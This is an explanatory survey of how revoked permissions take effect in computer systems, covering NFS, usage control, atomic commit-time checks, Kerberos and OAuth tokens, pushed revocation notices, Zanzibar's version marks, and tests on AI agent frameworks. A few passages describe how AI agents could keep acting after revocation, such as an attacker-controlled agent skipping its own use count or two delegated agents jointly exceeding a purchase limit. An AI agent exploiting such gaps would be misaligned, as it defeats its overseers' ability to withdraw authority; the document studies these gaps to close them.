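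Unix lets a user keep using a file that is already open after permission to use it is removed. The Network File System (NFS), which lets programs use files stored on another machine, instead checks permission on every read and write. FreeBSD's *NFS Implementation Issues* explains that a stateless server has to do this because it keeps no record of which files are open. Removing a permission therefore takes effect immediately, even for open files, according to *chmod(2)* in the Linux man-pages. Adding a permission may take longer to reach other machines, because they may keep copies of the file's old attributes.

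Engineers treated the faster revocation as a fault. A user on a local file system can open a file, remove everyone's permission to access it, and still write to it. Over NFS the same write would fail. The remedy in FreeBSD's notes is for the server to allow a file's owner access regardless of the permissions. Van der Linden (2003), in *CVS commit*, reported a change with a similar aim for NetBSD, another Unix-like system. He reasoned that programs read and write only files they have already opened successfully, so these operations should never fail for lack of permission. He changed the client to use the file's most recently known owner and group for these requests, which he said worked in most cases.

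This is sensible because a program that has opened a file may have no instructions for handling a refusal halfway through saving it, and the user could lose work. But an owner who has just discovered a confidential document in a shared folder cannot stop people who already have it open from reading it. Version 3 of NFS added a request that lets a client check permission with the server when it opens a file. The Open Group's *NFSPROC3_ACCESS* describes the reply as correct at the exact time of the server's checks but not necessarily afterwards, since the server can revoke permission at any time.

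Jaehong Park and Ravi Sandhu's usage control model, published in 2004 and known as UCON, gives designers a way to state which course they want. It separates a decision made before use from decisions made during use. If s is a user, o an object and r a right, the two rules have roughly this form:

- Before use: allowed(s, o, r) only if the starting condition holds.
- During use: stopped(s, o, r) whenever the continuing condition fails.

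A policy can check authority before access, during access, or both. Unix ordinarily checks a file's permissions only when a process opens it. A hospital might use both checks for patient records, so that a doctor can open a record only while on duty and the system closes it when the shift ends. The checks can depend on attributes of the user and the object, on things the user must do, and on circumstances such as the time of day.

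UCON makes the choice explicit, but a designer still has to implement it. If the hospital's system tests the continuing condition once a minute, a doctor may keep reading for up to a minute after the shift ends. Checking during use suits acts that last, such as reading a record or watching a film. The system can stop a payment that takes effect all at once only by refusing it beforehand.

### Making the check and the effect one step

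Checking again just before acting reduces the risk. If the payment program checks one second before paying instead of relying on Monday's check, the exposed period shrinks from 172,800 seconds to one. If managers are equally likely to withdraw an approval at any moment, the risk falls in the same proportion. That may be good enough for a company that worries only about unlucky timing.

A second check just before the act is a weaker defense against someone who can influence the timing. Santos-Grueiro assumes an attacker who can delay or reorder a program's work after a favorable check, and who could therefore stretch a one-second gap into an hour. Adding more checks does not solve the problem, because some interval always remains between the last check and the effect.

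The solution is to prevent the withdrawal of an approval from taking effect between the check and the act. If the company keeps approvals and payments in one database, the program can use a lock, which only one process can hold at a time.

1. The program takes the lock on the payment order. Anyone who wants to withdraw the approval must take the same lock.
2. The program reads the approval.
3. If the approval is live, the program records the payment as made. Otherwise it refuses.
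4. The program releases the lock.

If the manager gets the lock first, the program finds the approval withdrawn and refuses the payment. If the program gets it first, the manager has to wait until the authorized payment has gone through. This makes the check and the payment atomic, meaning that no other process can act between them. Santos-Grueiro tested this with LangGraph, a framework for building AI agents, by having a withdrawal arrive between the check and a write. The withdrawal waited for the write to finish when the lock was used, but without the lock the write went ahead after the withdrawal.

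Some systems offer an alternative to a lock called a conditional write, which changes a record only if it still has the value the writer expects. In a test with Git, which stores versions of program code, Santos-Grueiro kept the approval and the published code in one repository. A single transaction could then check the approval and the old version of the code before publishing the new one.

In the payment example, the atomic step must also be the commit point. If step 3 only records an instruction that another program sends to the bank an hour later, authority can be withdrawn during that hour, after the check but before the payment. The step must also read a source that changes when authority is withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro demonstrated a related weakness by causing the component that looks up the current state to report falsely that everything was up to date. The preliminary checks passed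 in all three systems tested, and every act that went through lacked authority.

### Why an unchanged resource is not a live approval

HTTP, the protocol that web browsers and servers use, has an atomic check called If-Match. A server labels each version of a resource with a tag. A client that wants to change the resource sends back the tag it last received, and the server makes the change only if that tag is still current. This stops two clerks who open the same record from unknowingly overwriting each other's work.

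If-Match checks only whether the resource has changed, not whether the approval still stands. On Wednesday the payment order may still name the same supplier, account and amount as on Monday. Its tag is then the same, so the check succeeds even though the manager has withdrawn her approval. Santos-Grueiro gives the equivalent case of a software release whose owner revokes the only approval while the files and their destination stay the same.

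The check can also refuse an act that is still authorized. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, somebody commented on a support ticket after the approval. The comment had no bearing on the approved change, but it gave the ticket a new version, so If-Match blocked the change. In all nine harmless cases of this general kind, checks limited to the facts each approval depended on allowed the act, while checks that used one change counter for the whole service refused it.

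A carefully managed transaction doesn't help either if it contains the wrong check. Atomix coordinates when an agent's actions take effect but leaves the application to judge whether they are valid. Santos-Grueiro ran it in ten trials with checks on the resource but none on the approval. All ten publications went ahead, six of them without authority. With an approval check inside the same database transaction, only the four authorized publications went ahead. Two of the six blocked publications had passed a preliminary check but failed the final one because the approval ended in between.

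### Tests of commit-time authorization

Santos-Grueiro proposes commit-time authorization, which requires a system to establish at the commit point that a complete and current approval covers the exact act. A program called CommitGate first examines the evidence. The component that makes the effect permanent then checks authority in the same atomic step.

The first set of tests used three small systems: a browser, a ticket service and a group of cooperating agents. Each system controlled both the approvals and the things they applied to. Santos-Grueiro ran eight cases on each, four with authority and four without, under four levels of protection, for a total of 96 runs. Every level allowed all 12 authorized cases. The results for the 12 unauthorized cases were:

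| Protection | Unauthorized acts that went through |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 |
| Recheck of the resource before acting | 9 of 12 |
| Atomic check of the full evidence | 0 of 12 |
| CommitGate followed by the same atomic check | 0 of 12 |

Timing explains only part of the difference between nine failures and zero. Three of the nine were races, in which authority ended after the recheck. Of the other six, three involved forged evidence, two involved missing evidence, and one came from a branch of the work that was no longer eligible to act. A recheck of the resource missed these six because it examined too little, and running it later would not have helped. Only the races support the case for an atomic step. The atomic check alone would have stopped every unauthorized act that CommitGate stopped, though CommitGate could also identify which evidence was missing.

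The second set placed approvals in one service and tickets in another, as many organizations do. An AI model prepared a change to a ticket, and the test then altered the approval while leaving the ticket at version 7. Santos-Grueiro compared five defenses in four situations, running each combination three times with each of five models, for a total of 300 runs. In the table, "wrongly applied" means the change went through without authority.

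| Situation | No check | If-Match | Client recheck | Staged recheck | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval remains in force | applied | applied | applied | applied | applied |
| Approval ends before the recheck | wrongly applied | wrongly applied | refused | refused | refused |
| Approval ends after the recheck | wrongly applied | wrongly applied | wrongly applied | wrongly applied | refused |
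| A new approval replaces the old one | applied | applied | applied | applied | applied |

In the client recheck, the program reads the current state of both services before sending its request. The staged recheck also reads both services without preventing either from changing. Both rechecks caught approvals that had ended before the read but missed those that ended after it. If-Match missed both kinds of ended approval because the ticket never changed.

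All 15 runs of each combination had the same outcome because each model had already prepared its request before the approval changed, and the defense alone determined what happened next. The 300 runs show that the defenses behave as expected from their designs, but they are not 300 independent pieces of evidence, and Santos-Grueiro does not use them to estimate how often such failures occur in practice.

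### Reservations between two services

The ticket service can lock its own tickets, but it cannot stop the approval service from recording a withdrawal at the same moment. The reservation in the last column addresses this problem by having the approval service grant the ticket service limited, temporary authority.

1. The program asks the approval service for permission to make one exact change.
2. The approval service checks that the approval is live. It then issues a reservation that names the approval, the change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a number that it will never use again.
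3. The program sends the reservation to the ticket service with its request.
4. In one atomic step, the ticket service checks the reservation, marks its number as used and changes the ticket.

The ticket service now holds everything it needs to make the final decision. If the manager withdraws the approval before step 2, the approval service issues nothing. If she withdraws it afterward, the change can still go through until the reservation expires. The reservation is the short-lived irrevocable grant described earlier, and the company's rules must allow it.

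The delay between issuing the reservation and accepting it is limited. Suppose the reservation has lifetime τ and each service's clock is within ε of true time. If the approval service issues the reservation at true time t₀, its clock reads at most t₀ + ε, so the expiry time is at most t₀ + ε + τ. The ticket service's clock may be slow by ε, so the service may accept the reservation until true time t₀ + τ + 2ε. With a lifetime of one second and clocks within one millisecond of true time, the limit is 1.002 seconds after issue. Santos-Grueiro compares this guarantee to weak stale-safety.

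In a small scripted test with numbered clock ticks, the approval service issues a reservation at tick 10 that expires at tick 12, and someone revokes the approval at tick 11. The ticket service still accepts the reservation at tick 12, but refuses it at tick 13 and refuses any second use. In the 300-run comparison, every revocation came before the approval service would have issued a reservation, so the clean results for reservations do not cover the one situation in which they permit an act after revocation. Santos-Grueiro verified the time limit with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, but the proof covers a model of the design and not the software itself.

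A shorter reservation lifetime reduces how long a revoked approval remains usable, but more reservations expire before anyone can use them. A longer lifetime does not help if the ticket changes. When 16 workers held reservations for the same version of one ticket, only one could succeed, because the first change gave the ticket a new version and invalidated the other 15 reservations.

*CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), a paper by the two founders of the security company ZAST.AI, describes a system that also uses single-use permits tied to an exact action but checks again for revocation at the final step. In Santos-Grueiro's comparison, the system refused a permit whose underlying approval had ended during the permit's lifetime, whereas a reservation would have gone through. However, it allowed a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket to be used to change version 8, which a reservation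 would have prevented.

A system can check for revocation at the final step only if it can reach reliable revocation information at that moment. Zheng and Yang designed their system to reject an action or refer it to a person when evidence is missing. Two separate services could instead coordinate the final step, each keeping its records locked until both have agreed to proceed. The manager's withdrawal would then have to wait, as it does with a single database. But if one service failed after the other had agreed, the service that had agreed might have to keep its records locked until the failed one recovered.

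## Keeping a remembered decision up to date

Most systems act on a stored answer instead of consulting the source of authority at every commit point, and rely on some method of correcting that answer when authority changes. The stored answer is often a token, a digital credential that records what its holder may do, usually until an expiry time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) describes every token in a distributed system as a cached copy of a permission that existed when the issuer created the token. After a revocation, the system still acts on the old decision for a period called the staleness window. Designers limit this window in four main ways: they let the copy expire, send notice of the withdrawal to every copy, ask the issuer at each use, or attach a version mark that forces a sufficiently recent check.

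### Why systems cache decisions

Caching saves Google's permission system a lot of work. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes a single service that checks permissions for Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other applications. One search can require tens or hundreds of checks, because each result might be a file the user isn't allowed to see, and the whole response has to arrive within a few hundred milliseconds. A single check that needed a round trip to another continent could use up much of that time.

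The second reason is load. In a sample week in December 2018, Zanzibar handled up to 4.2 million checks and 25,000 permission changes per second. That is roughly 170 checks for every change, so a repeated check nearly always gives the same answer. Many checks concern the same few popular groups, and without caching they could overload the database servers that hold those groups' records.

Caching also lets people work when they cannot reach the source. In Krishnan and colleagues' example, group members read encrypted documents offline. Even a permanently connected service loses access to the source when the source fails. Pang and colleagues note that if Zanzibar did not respond, the applications relying on it would have to deny their users access.

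### Expiry

With expiry, the issuer writes an end time into the credential, and whoever accepts the credential checks that time against a clock. Kerberos, a login system developed at MIT and used in Windows networks, works this way.

1. Jones logs in. The central Kerberos server verifies the password and gives Jones's computer a first ticket, which it can use to obtain others.
2. The computer asks for a ticket to the file server. The central server writes Jones's name and an end time into a new ticket and encrypts it with a key that only it and the file server know.
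3. The file server decrypts the ticket, which proves that the central server made it, and checks the end time. It does not contact the central server.
4. The company dismisses Jones and disables the account. The central server issues no more tickets, but the file server accepts the old one until it expires.

The ticket establishes only who Jones is, and the remembered decision is that Jones has a valid account. The file server still applies its own access control list. The Kerberos standard, RFC 4120, recommends a maximum ticket lifetime of one day, and Windows domains use ten hours by default. Both let a user renew a ticket for up to a week. Each renewal goes through the central server, which can refuse it, so Jones could work all week on renewed tickets without a week-long staleness window.

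OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a program use a service on someone's behalf without knowing their password, uses expiry in a similar way. An issuer, called the authorization server, gives the program an access token to present to the service, and often a refresh token to exchange for a new access token when the old one expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation*, documentation for its login service, Entra, access tokens last one hour by default, and Entra can re-evaluate the user's access at each refresh. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) puts the normal lifetime at 60 to 90 minutes. If an administrator deletes a user's account, Azure DevOps, a service for software teams, may take up to an hour to detect the deletion, according to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* guide for that service.

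Many access tokens are self-contained. The token itself names the user, the permitted acts and the expiry time, and the issuer signs the whole text. The service then needs only this test:

accept = (the signature matches the issuer's public key) and (the time now is before the expiry time)

Revoking the token does not change its text, the issuer's key or the time, so the test gives the same result immediately before and after the revocation. A service that never asks the issuer therefore cannot distinguish a revoked token from a live one. The issuer could replace its signing key, but once services stopped accepting the old key, every token signed with it would fail, including those of people who had done nothing wrong.

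If an issuer creates a token at time t₀ with lifetime L and someone revokes it at time r, the staleness window is t₀ + L − r, which is at most L. A one-hour token issued at 10:00 and revoked at 10:20 works for another 40 minutes. Inaccurate clocks can lengthen the window, and Kerberos systems commonly allow clocks to differ by up to five minutes.

The guarantee holds even if no one receives the revocation message. Expiry also restores part of the fail-safe default that caching removes. If the finance manager's approval lasted 24 hours, Monday's approval would have expired by Wednesday even if Tuesday's withdrawal had never arrived. The payment program would then have needed a new approval, and without a reply from the manager it would not have made the payment.

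Shortening a token's lifetime reduces how long a decision can be out of date but makes everyone more dependent on the issuer. Cutting the lifetime from 60 minutes to five means 12 times as many renewals. If renewals are spread evenly and the issuer goes down for ten minutes, about a sixth of users with one-hour tokens lose access before it recovers, compared with all users with five-minute tokens. Microsoft reports that when it tried shorter lifetimes, they made its services less reliable and less pleasant to use without eliminating the risk.

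### Notice pushed to every copy

A system can instead correct each copy when authority changes, as Multics did with its back-pointers. SELinux, a security system built into many versions of Linux, does this inside a single machine. Its policy is a large set of rules for what each kind of program may do to each kind of object. Applying the rules takes time, so Linux keeps recent results in the access vector cache.

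1. A program tries to read a file. Linux looks in the cache for a decision about that kind of program and that kind of file.
2. If it finds none, the security server, the part of the system that interprets the policy, works out the answer and the cache stores it.
3. An administrator loads a new policy. Linux gives it a higher sequence number and empties the cache.
4. The program tries to read the file again. The cache has no answer, so the security server applies the new policy.

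The sequence number keeps the cache from storing a decision made under an old policy after the policy has changed. This could otherwise happen if the security server was still working out an answer under the old policy when Linux emptied the cache. Each answer therefore carries the number of the policy that produced it, and the cache does not store an answer whose number is out of date. Saltzer and Schroeder's repair for the shadow registers guarded against the same danger.

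SELinux also narrows the gap that Unix leaves for open files. When a program reads or writes through a descriptor, Linux repeats the SELinux check if the policy or the relevant security labels have changed since the program opened the file. The repeated check does not cover a file that the program has mapped into its memory, because the program can read the contents without making another request to the system.

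One machine can clear its own cache without using the network. Across several machines, revocation notices take time to arrive, and some recipients may be switched off. The issuer must either wait for every recipient to confirm receipt, which lets one disconnected machine delay the revocation indefinitely, or declare the revocation complete without that machine, which may still allow what the issuer has forbidden. Parakhin makes this point about AI agents, and it applies to any recipient that can go offline.

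#### Notices between organizations

Companies often let employees use one login for services run by other companies. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, has published specifications for sending security notices between these companies. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the kinds of notice, and *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how to deliver them. The foundation announced in September 2025 that it had approved both as final specifications (OpenID Foundation, 2025).

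Suppose Jones uses the company's login to enter a supplier's ordering portal.

1. The portal sets up a stream with the company's login service and specifies the kinds of event it wants to hear about.
2. An administrator at the company ends Jones's session.
3. The login service creates a signed notice of type "session revoked" that identifies the session. The notice can also give the time of the revocation.
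4. The login service sends the notice to the portal, or keeps it until the portal next collects its notices.
5. The portal ends its own session for Jones.

In step 4, collection is the default if the portal names no delivery method. Collecting every five minutes can lengthen the staleness window by up to five minutes. The portal can use the time given in step 3 to work out afterward how long it relied on the old decision. In one sample notice, the revocation happened 168 seconds before the login service created the notice.

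Other notices concern changes in the facts behind a decision. They report that a device no longer complies with security rules, that a user's risk level has risen, or that a fact stated in a token, such as the user's role, has changed. These notices cover more than a revocation register does, but still only facts that the sender can observe.

The specifications do not require step 5. Under the framework, each deployment decides whether to treat a notice as information or as a binding instruction. A notice can also be lost before it reaches the portal. While a stream is paused, the sender should hold its notices for later, but Tulshibagwale and colleagues allow it to drop some of them. If the stream is disabled, the sender does not hold any.

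When revocations are rare, a working stream may carry no notices for days and look exactly like a broken one. The framework therefore lets the receiver request a test notice containing a short text it supplies. If the sender's notice arrives through the stream with that text, delivery was working at that moment. A portal that tests once an hour might take about an hour to discover that its stream has failed. The 2025 framework only recommends that senders support these tests, but a July 2026 draft, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), would require every compliant sender to offer them and every receiver to be able to request them.

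#### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft built its own service, continuous access evaluation, on the OpenID profile. It opened a public preview in October 2020 and made the service generally available in January 2022, according to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026). Microsoft describes what happens when an administrator revokes a user's sessions:

1. Outlook, an email program, obtains an access token from Entra.
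2. The administrator revokes Jones's sessions, and Entra notifies Exchange Online, the service that holds the mail.
3. Outlook presents its token, which has a correct signature and has not expired. Exchange also looks for revocation notices about Jones, finds one and refuses access.
4. The refusal contains an instruction called a claim challenge. Outlook bypasses its stored token and returns to Entra, which requires Jones to log in again.

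The claim challenge is necessary because Outlook also keeps a cached decision. Before claim challenges, programs reused any token that had not expired, so a program that doesn't understand the challenge could keep presenting the same token. Microsoft therefore gives such programs ordinary one-hour tokens.

The documented delays depend on what has changed:

| Change | Delay before it takes effect |
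|---|---|
| The user leaves an approved range of network addresses | None, where the service enforces the location policy |
| An administrator disables an account, changes a password or revokes sessions | Usually near real time, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes an access policy | Up to one day, or two hours in some cases |
| An administrator changes a group's membership | Up to one day |
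| Any of these, when the program or service does not support the system | Until the token expires, by default one hour after issue |

The service needs no notice of a change in network address, because it sees the address with every request and already holds a copy of the location policy. Group changes take effect slowly because Entra has to copy them to each service. An administrator who removes Jones from a group and cannot wait a day can also revoke Jones's sessions, which forces a new login within minutes.

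Exceptions include guest accounts, which the system does not support, and people editing a document with others, who may keep access until they close the document or the program. Restoring access can also be slow. After an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, Exchange typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognize the change.

When a program supports continuous access evaluation, Microsoft extends the lifetime of its access tokens from one hour to up to 28 hours. Microsoft argues that revocation now depends on notices and policy checks, so longer lifetimes make applications more stable "without affecting security posture." Office 365 IT Pros responds that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. Microsoft's argument holds as long as the notice arrives. If a notice is lost and nothing else triggers a refusal, the token might work for another day, whereas a one-hour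 token would soon expire and send the program back to Entra. Changes in group membership can take a day to reach the service, so with longer lifetimes they may also take effect later than they would under plain expiry.

### Asking the issuer at each use

A service can avoid keeping its own copy of the decision by asking the issuer about every token it receives. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines a standard way for OAuth services to do this.

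1. A program presents its access token to the service.
2. The service sends the token to the issuer's introspection endpoint, an address set up for such questions.
3. The issuer looks up the token and replies that it is active or inactive. The reply can also state whose token it is and what it permits.
4. The service refuses an inactive token. If the token is active, the service decides whether it covers the request.

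The issuer decides what counts as an active token. Richer gives the usual conditions: this issuer created the token, it has not expired, nobody has revoked it, and it is valid at the service making the query. These conditions concern only the token, so the service has to check separately whether the particular act is allowed.

The answer is as current as the issuer's records were when it replied, so the only remaining delay is the time the reply takes to arrive and the time the service takes to act on it.

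Checking every request with the issuer creates heavy traffic. Suppose 10,000 users hold one-hour tokens and together make 1,000 requests a second. If the service relies on expiry alone, the issuer handles about three renewals a second. If the service checks every request, the issuer must also handle 1,000 checks a second, and each user waits for the result.

Asking also makes the service depend on the issuer being available at all times. A cautious service refuses a request if the issuer does not reply, so an outage at the issuer stops legitimate work at every such service. A service that relies on pushed notices continues to allow access when it receives none, because it assumes that nothing has changed. A company might reasonably prefer refusal when releasing a payment and continued access when showing the lunch menu.

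RFC 7662 lets services cache the issuer's replies, which reduces traffic but again creates a period when a service may accept a revoked token. If a service keeps each reply for half the lifetime of a one-hour token, a token revoked just after the service asks can work for another 30 minutes. Because the service still uses introspection, a reviewer who doesn't check the cache settings could easily believe that revocation takes effect immediately.

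#### What token revocation reaches

OAuth's separate standard for token revocation, RFC 7009, only lets a program tell the issuer that it no longer needs a token, for example when the user logs out.

1. The program sends the token to the issuer's revocation endpoint and identifies itself.
2. The issuer checks that the token belongs to this program.
3. The issuer marks the token as invalid in its own records.

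The standard requires issuers to let a program revoke refresh tokens, and recommends that they do the same for access tokens. If the program revokes a refresh token, an issuer that can also revoke access tokens should invalidate the access tokens based on the same grant.

No step in this procedure notifies the services that accept the token. The effect of a revocation therefore depends on how each party checks:

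- The issuer refuses to exchange a revoked refresh token, so the program cannot obtain new access tokens with it.
- A service that uses introspection learns of the revocation the next time it asks.
- A service that keeps introspection replies may accept the access token until the stored reply lapses.
- A service that checks only the signature and expiry time accepts the access token until it expires.

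The revocation request also comes from the program that holds the token. A program controlled by an attacker is unlikely to make that request, so a manager who wants to stop it needs another way to instruct the issuer, such as an administrator's control panel. According to Insinuator, client programs notify the issuer of revocations under the revocation standard, whereas under Microsoft's continuous access evaluation the issuer and the services exchange information about security changes directly.

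### Version marks and the "new enemy" problem

Asking the issuer for the latest answer is slow when its records are spread across the world. Zanzibar keeps copies of its permissions in more than 30 locations, so making every check wait for the newest data would require messages between regions. A somewhat old answer is often good enough if it reflects one particular change. An application can use a version mark to specify how recent the answer must be.

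Pang and colleagues developed this method to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem, in which someone who has just lost access sees material added afterward.

#### Changes applied out of order

Alice owns a folder that Bob can read. Suppose the following changes take place:

1. At 10:00:00, Alice removes Bob from the folder's access control list.
2. At 10:00:05, at Alice's request, Charlie moves new documents into the folder. Each document now takes its readers from the folder's list.

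Bob should never be able to read these documents. But if a server receives the second change before the first, its copy shows the documents in the folder and Bob still on the folder's list. The server will then let Bob read them, even though that combination never existed at the source.

Zanzibar prevents this by giving every change a timestamp and answering each check from a single snapshot. A snapshot for time T contains every change made up to T and none made later. The timestamps come from Spanner, Google's worldwide database, which guarantees that if one change leads to another, the first has the earlier timestamp. This holds even if Alice gives Charlie the instruction by telephone and no computer records the call.

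| State used for the check | Is Bob on the folder's list? | Do the documents use that list? | Can Bob read them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot at 9:59:59 | Yes | No | No |
| Snapshot at 10:00:03 | No | No | No |
| Snapshot at 10:00:06 | No | Yes | No |
| Second change without the first | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Bob gets access only in the last row, which no snapshot can produce. Even the oldest snapshot gives a safe answer here, because it also predates the documents being added to the folder. Correct ordering is therefore enough in this case, however old the snapshot is.

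#### An old list applied to new content

Ordering alone does not solve the second case, in which Alice removes Bob from a single document and Charlie then adds confidential text to it. An application such as Google Drive stores the text, while Zanzibar stores the permissions, so a check on the new text could use a snapshot of the permissions from before Bob's removal. That snapshot would accurately show who had access at the time, but not who may read text written later.

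Zanzibar's solution is a consistency token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp that applications cannot read. Unlike an access token, it gives its holder no permission.

1. At 10:00:00, Alice removes Bob from the document's list.
2. At 10:00:05, Charlie saves the new text. The application asks Zanzibar whether Charlie may edit the document, and Zanzibar checks the latest permissions.
3. Zanzibar approves the edit and returns a zookie for 10:00:05. The application stores it together with the new text in one atomic step.
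4. At 10:00:07, Bob tries to open the document. The application sends the stored zookie with its permission check.
5. The nearest copy of the permissions is complete only up to 9:59:58, when Bob was still on the list. The zookie rules out that snapshot, so Zanzibar obtains one from 10:00:05 or later.
6. The newer snapshot includes Alice's change, and Zanzibar refuses Bob.

Let T_removal be the timestamp of Bob's removal, T_text the timestamp in the zookie and T_check the time of the snapshot. Spanner guarantees that T_removal < T_text, and the zookie requires T_text ≤ T_check. Therefore T_removal < T_check, so the snapshot used for the check includes the removal. Without the zookie in step 4, Zanzibar could have used the snapshot from 9:59:58 and shown Bob the new text.

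The zookie sets only a minimum snapshot time, so Zanzibar can choose any later snapshot. It can round timestamps up to the next second or ten seconds so that many checks use the same snapshot and share cached results. It labels each cached result with the snapshot's time and does not reuse it for a different snapshot. Checks with zookies more than ten seconds old rarely need data from another region, and they outnumber checks with newer zookies by about 100 to one. Most users therefore get a fast local answer, and the slower checks mainly concern documents that somebody has just changed.

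#### Limits of the guarantee

A zookie protects new content from people who had already lost access, but it does not make every revocation immediate. If Alice removes Bob and nobody edits the document afterward, its stored zookie is older than the removal. A check may then use a snapshot from before the removal, so Bob can briefly keep reading text he could already see. This resembles Krishnan and colleagues' weak stale-safety, which is also less strict for an old document than for one added since the last refresh. An application that must enforce the removal immediately can use the zookie that Zanzibar returns for the removal.

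The method depends on the application storing the zookie and including it in each check. Otherwise, Zanzibar chooses a reasonably recent snapshot, which may still be too old for the new text. A delay in copying permissions between regions is less dangerous, because the zookie makes Zanzibar fetch newer data or wait for it. The user then sees a slow response, or an error if no copy is recent enough.

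A version mark would not by itself stop Wednesday's mistaken payment. If the payment order carried a mark from Monday, a check against Monday evening's permissions would be recent enough to satisfy the mark but would miss Tuesday's withdrawal. The program would need a mark from the withdrawal, but if it had received one, it would already have reason to check again. It would do better to follow Zanzibar's rule for edits, which requires a check against the latest permissions. Even under that rule, Charlie could lose permission to edit between the check and the save, because Zanzibar does not require the application to do both in one transaction.

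Many systems combine these methods. Microsoft uses pushed notices, with expiry as a fallback, and an OAuth service can cache introspection responses for a few seconds. The table compares each method separately.

| Method | Who must be reachable | What limits the staleness | What happens if a message is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The issuer, at each renewal | The credential's lifetime, plus any clock error | Revocation needs no message. If a renewal fails, a legitimate user loses access. |
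| Pushed notice | Every holder of a copy, when authority changes | Delivery time, or the copy's expiry if the notice never arrives | The holder continues to allow access until another notice arrives or the copy expires. |
| Asking the issuer | The issuer, at each use | The time between the issuer's reply and the act, plus any caching of replies | The service has no answer and must refuse, try again or rely on an older reply. |
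| Version mark | A store with permissions at least as recent as the mark, at each use | The mark, for changes made before it; the age of the chosen snapshot, for later ones | If a permission update is delayed, the check is slower or fails. If the application loses the mark, the system may apply an old list to new content. |

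## How much can go wrong before a withdrawal takes effect

A one-minute staleness window hardly matters when a clerk sends two payments an hour, but a program that sends 100 a second can send 6,000 in that minute. Parakhin argues that existing login and permission systems assume human users, who make perhaps one request a second, and that designers should treat the actor's speed as a security risk in itself.

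### Limits on unauthorized acts

Let r be the time at which the issuer records a revocation, and e the last moment at which any system still acts on the old decision. The staleness window is W = e − r. If the holder of a credential performs at most v acts per unit of time, the number of unauthorized acts is at most v × W. The methods limit this number in different ways:

| Method | Longest staleness window | Most unauthorized acts |
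|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The remaining lifetime, at most the full lifetime L | v × remaining lifetime, at most v × L |
| Pushed notice | The delivery delay d | v × d |
| Periodic check | The interval c between checks, plus the delay d | v × (c + d) |
| Credential good for n uses | No fixed limit | n |

The last row works differently from the others.

1. The issuer gives the holder a credential good for n acts.
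2. The holder has performed k of them when someone revokes the authority.
3. The holder can perform the remaining n − k acts.
4. The holder asks for a new credential, and the issuer refuses.

The number of unauthorized acts is n − k, which is at most n. The holder's speed doesn't change this limit, because a faster holder only reaches step 4 sooner.

The argument assumes that somebody counts honestly. In Parakhin's algorithm, the agent holds the count and asks for a new credential when it reaches zero. An agent under an attacker's control could skip that step, so in practice the service that accepts the credential has to count. If several services accept it and each counts to 50 separately, the holder gets 50 acts at each. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the smallest case. An agent with permission to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents, each with a limit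 of one, and together they buy two items without either exceeding its limit.

The survey's remedy is a shared count, from which a service checks the remaining quantity and reserves part of it in one atomic step. But a service that contacts the shared count at every use could check for revocation in the same message, so there would be little reason left for a use limit. Use limits reduce traffic mainly when one service does all the counting, or when the issuer splits the 50 uses into fixed shares.

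### When a notice arrives but changes nothing

The limit for pushed notice holds only if d covers delivery all the way to the place where calls are accepted or refused. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested a system that confirms delivery too early. They set up eight gateways, the programs through which agents reach files and a database. Two receivers each collected revocation notices and passed them to four gateways. A network rule then stopped one receiver from reaching its gateways.

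That receiver accepted each notice, stored it and confirmed delivery, so on the sender's side the revocation appeared to have succeeded, but the receiver's four gateways went on allowing calls. In each of 30 rounds, and in 30 more on a second set of machines, 112 of the 225 calls made after revocation still took effect. When Liu and colleagues removed the rule and the notice got through, no calls took effect. The 112 is the number of calls they had assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so it doesn't measure how often such faults happen. The test does show that a designer who measures d only up to the confirmation can get a figure of a few milliseconds when the true delay has no upper limit. If the gateways' stored decisions also expire, the limit returns to v × L.

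### Parakhin's simulation

Parakhin compared the four methods in a simulation that advances in ticks, units of time with no fixed length. The simulation covers three invented businesses. In the first, a bank revokes a payment agent's authority and that of the agents below it. In the second, one program copies sales records at a constant 100 operations per tick and loses its authority at the start. In the third, agents suddenly speed up to 12 operations per tick, and a monitoring program revokes their authority. Parakhin ran each method ten times for each business, for a total of 120 runs. The table gives the average number of unauthorized operations, with the setting in brackets.

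| Method | Bank | Sales records | Sudden burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 29.9 (120 ticks) | 6,000 (60 ticks) | 2,950.8 (3,000 ticks) |
| Pushed notice | 14.9 (10-tick delay) | 500 (5-tick delay) | 108.0 (10-tick delay) |
| Periodic check | 35.3 (every 40 ticks) | 2,400 (every 23 ticks) | 10.8 (every 10 ticks) |
| Use limit | 32.3 (60 uses) | 50 (50 uses) | 16.0 (100 uses) |

The figure of 2,400 depends on a checking interval of 23 ticks. Parakhin derives it as 100 × (23 + 1), which allows one tick of delay, although the scenario's stated network delay is five ticks. A five-tick delay would raise the formula's limit to 2,800. The result is within that limit, but it is an "exact" match only for a one-tick delay.

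The sales results were the same in all ten runs because nothing in that scenario varies. This is better described as a check that the program implements the formulas, since 6,000 is just 100 multiplied by 60. Parakhin, however, takes it as proof that the limits are exact. None of the numbers came from a deployed system.

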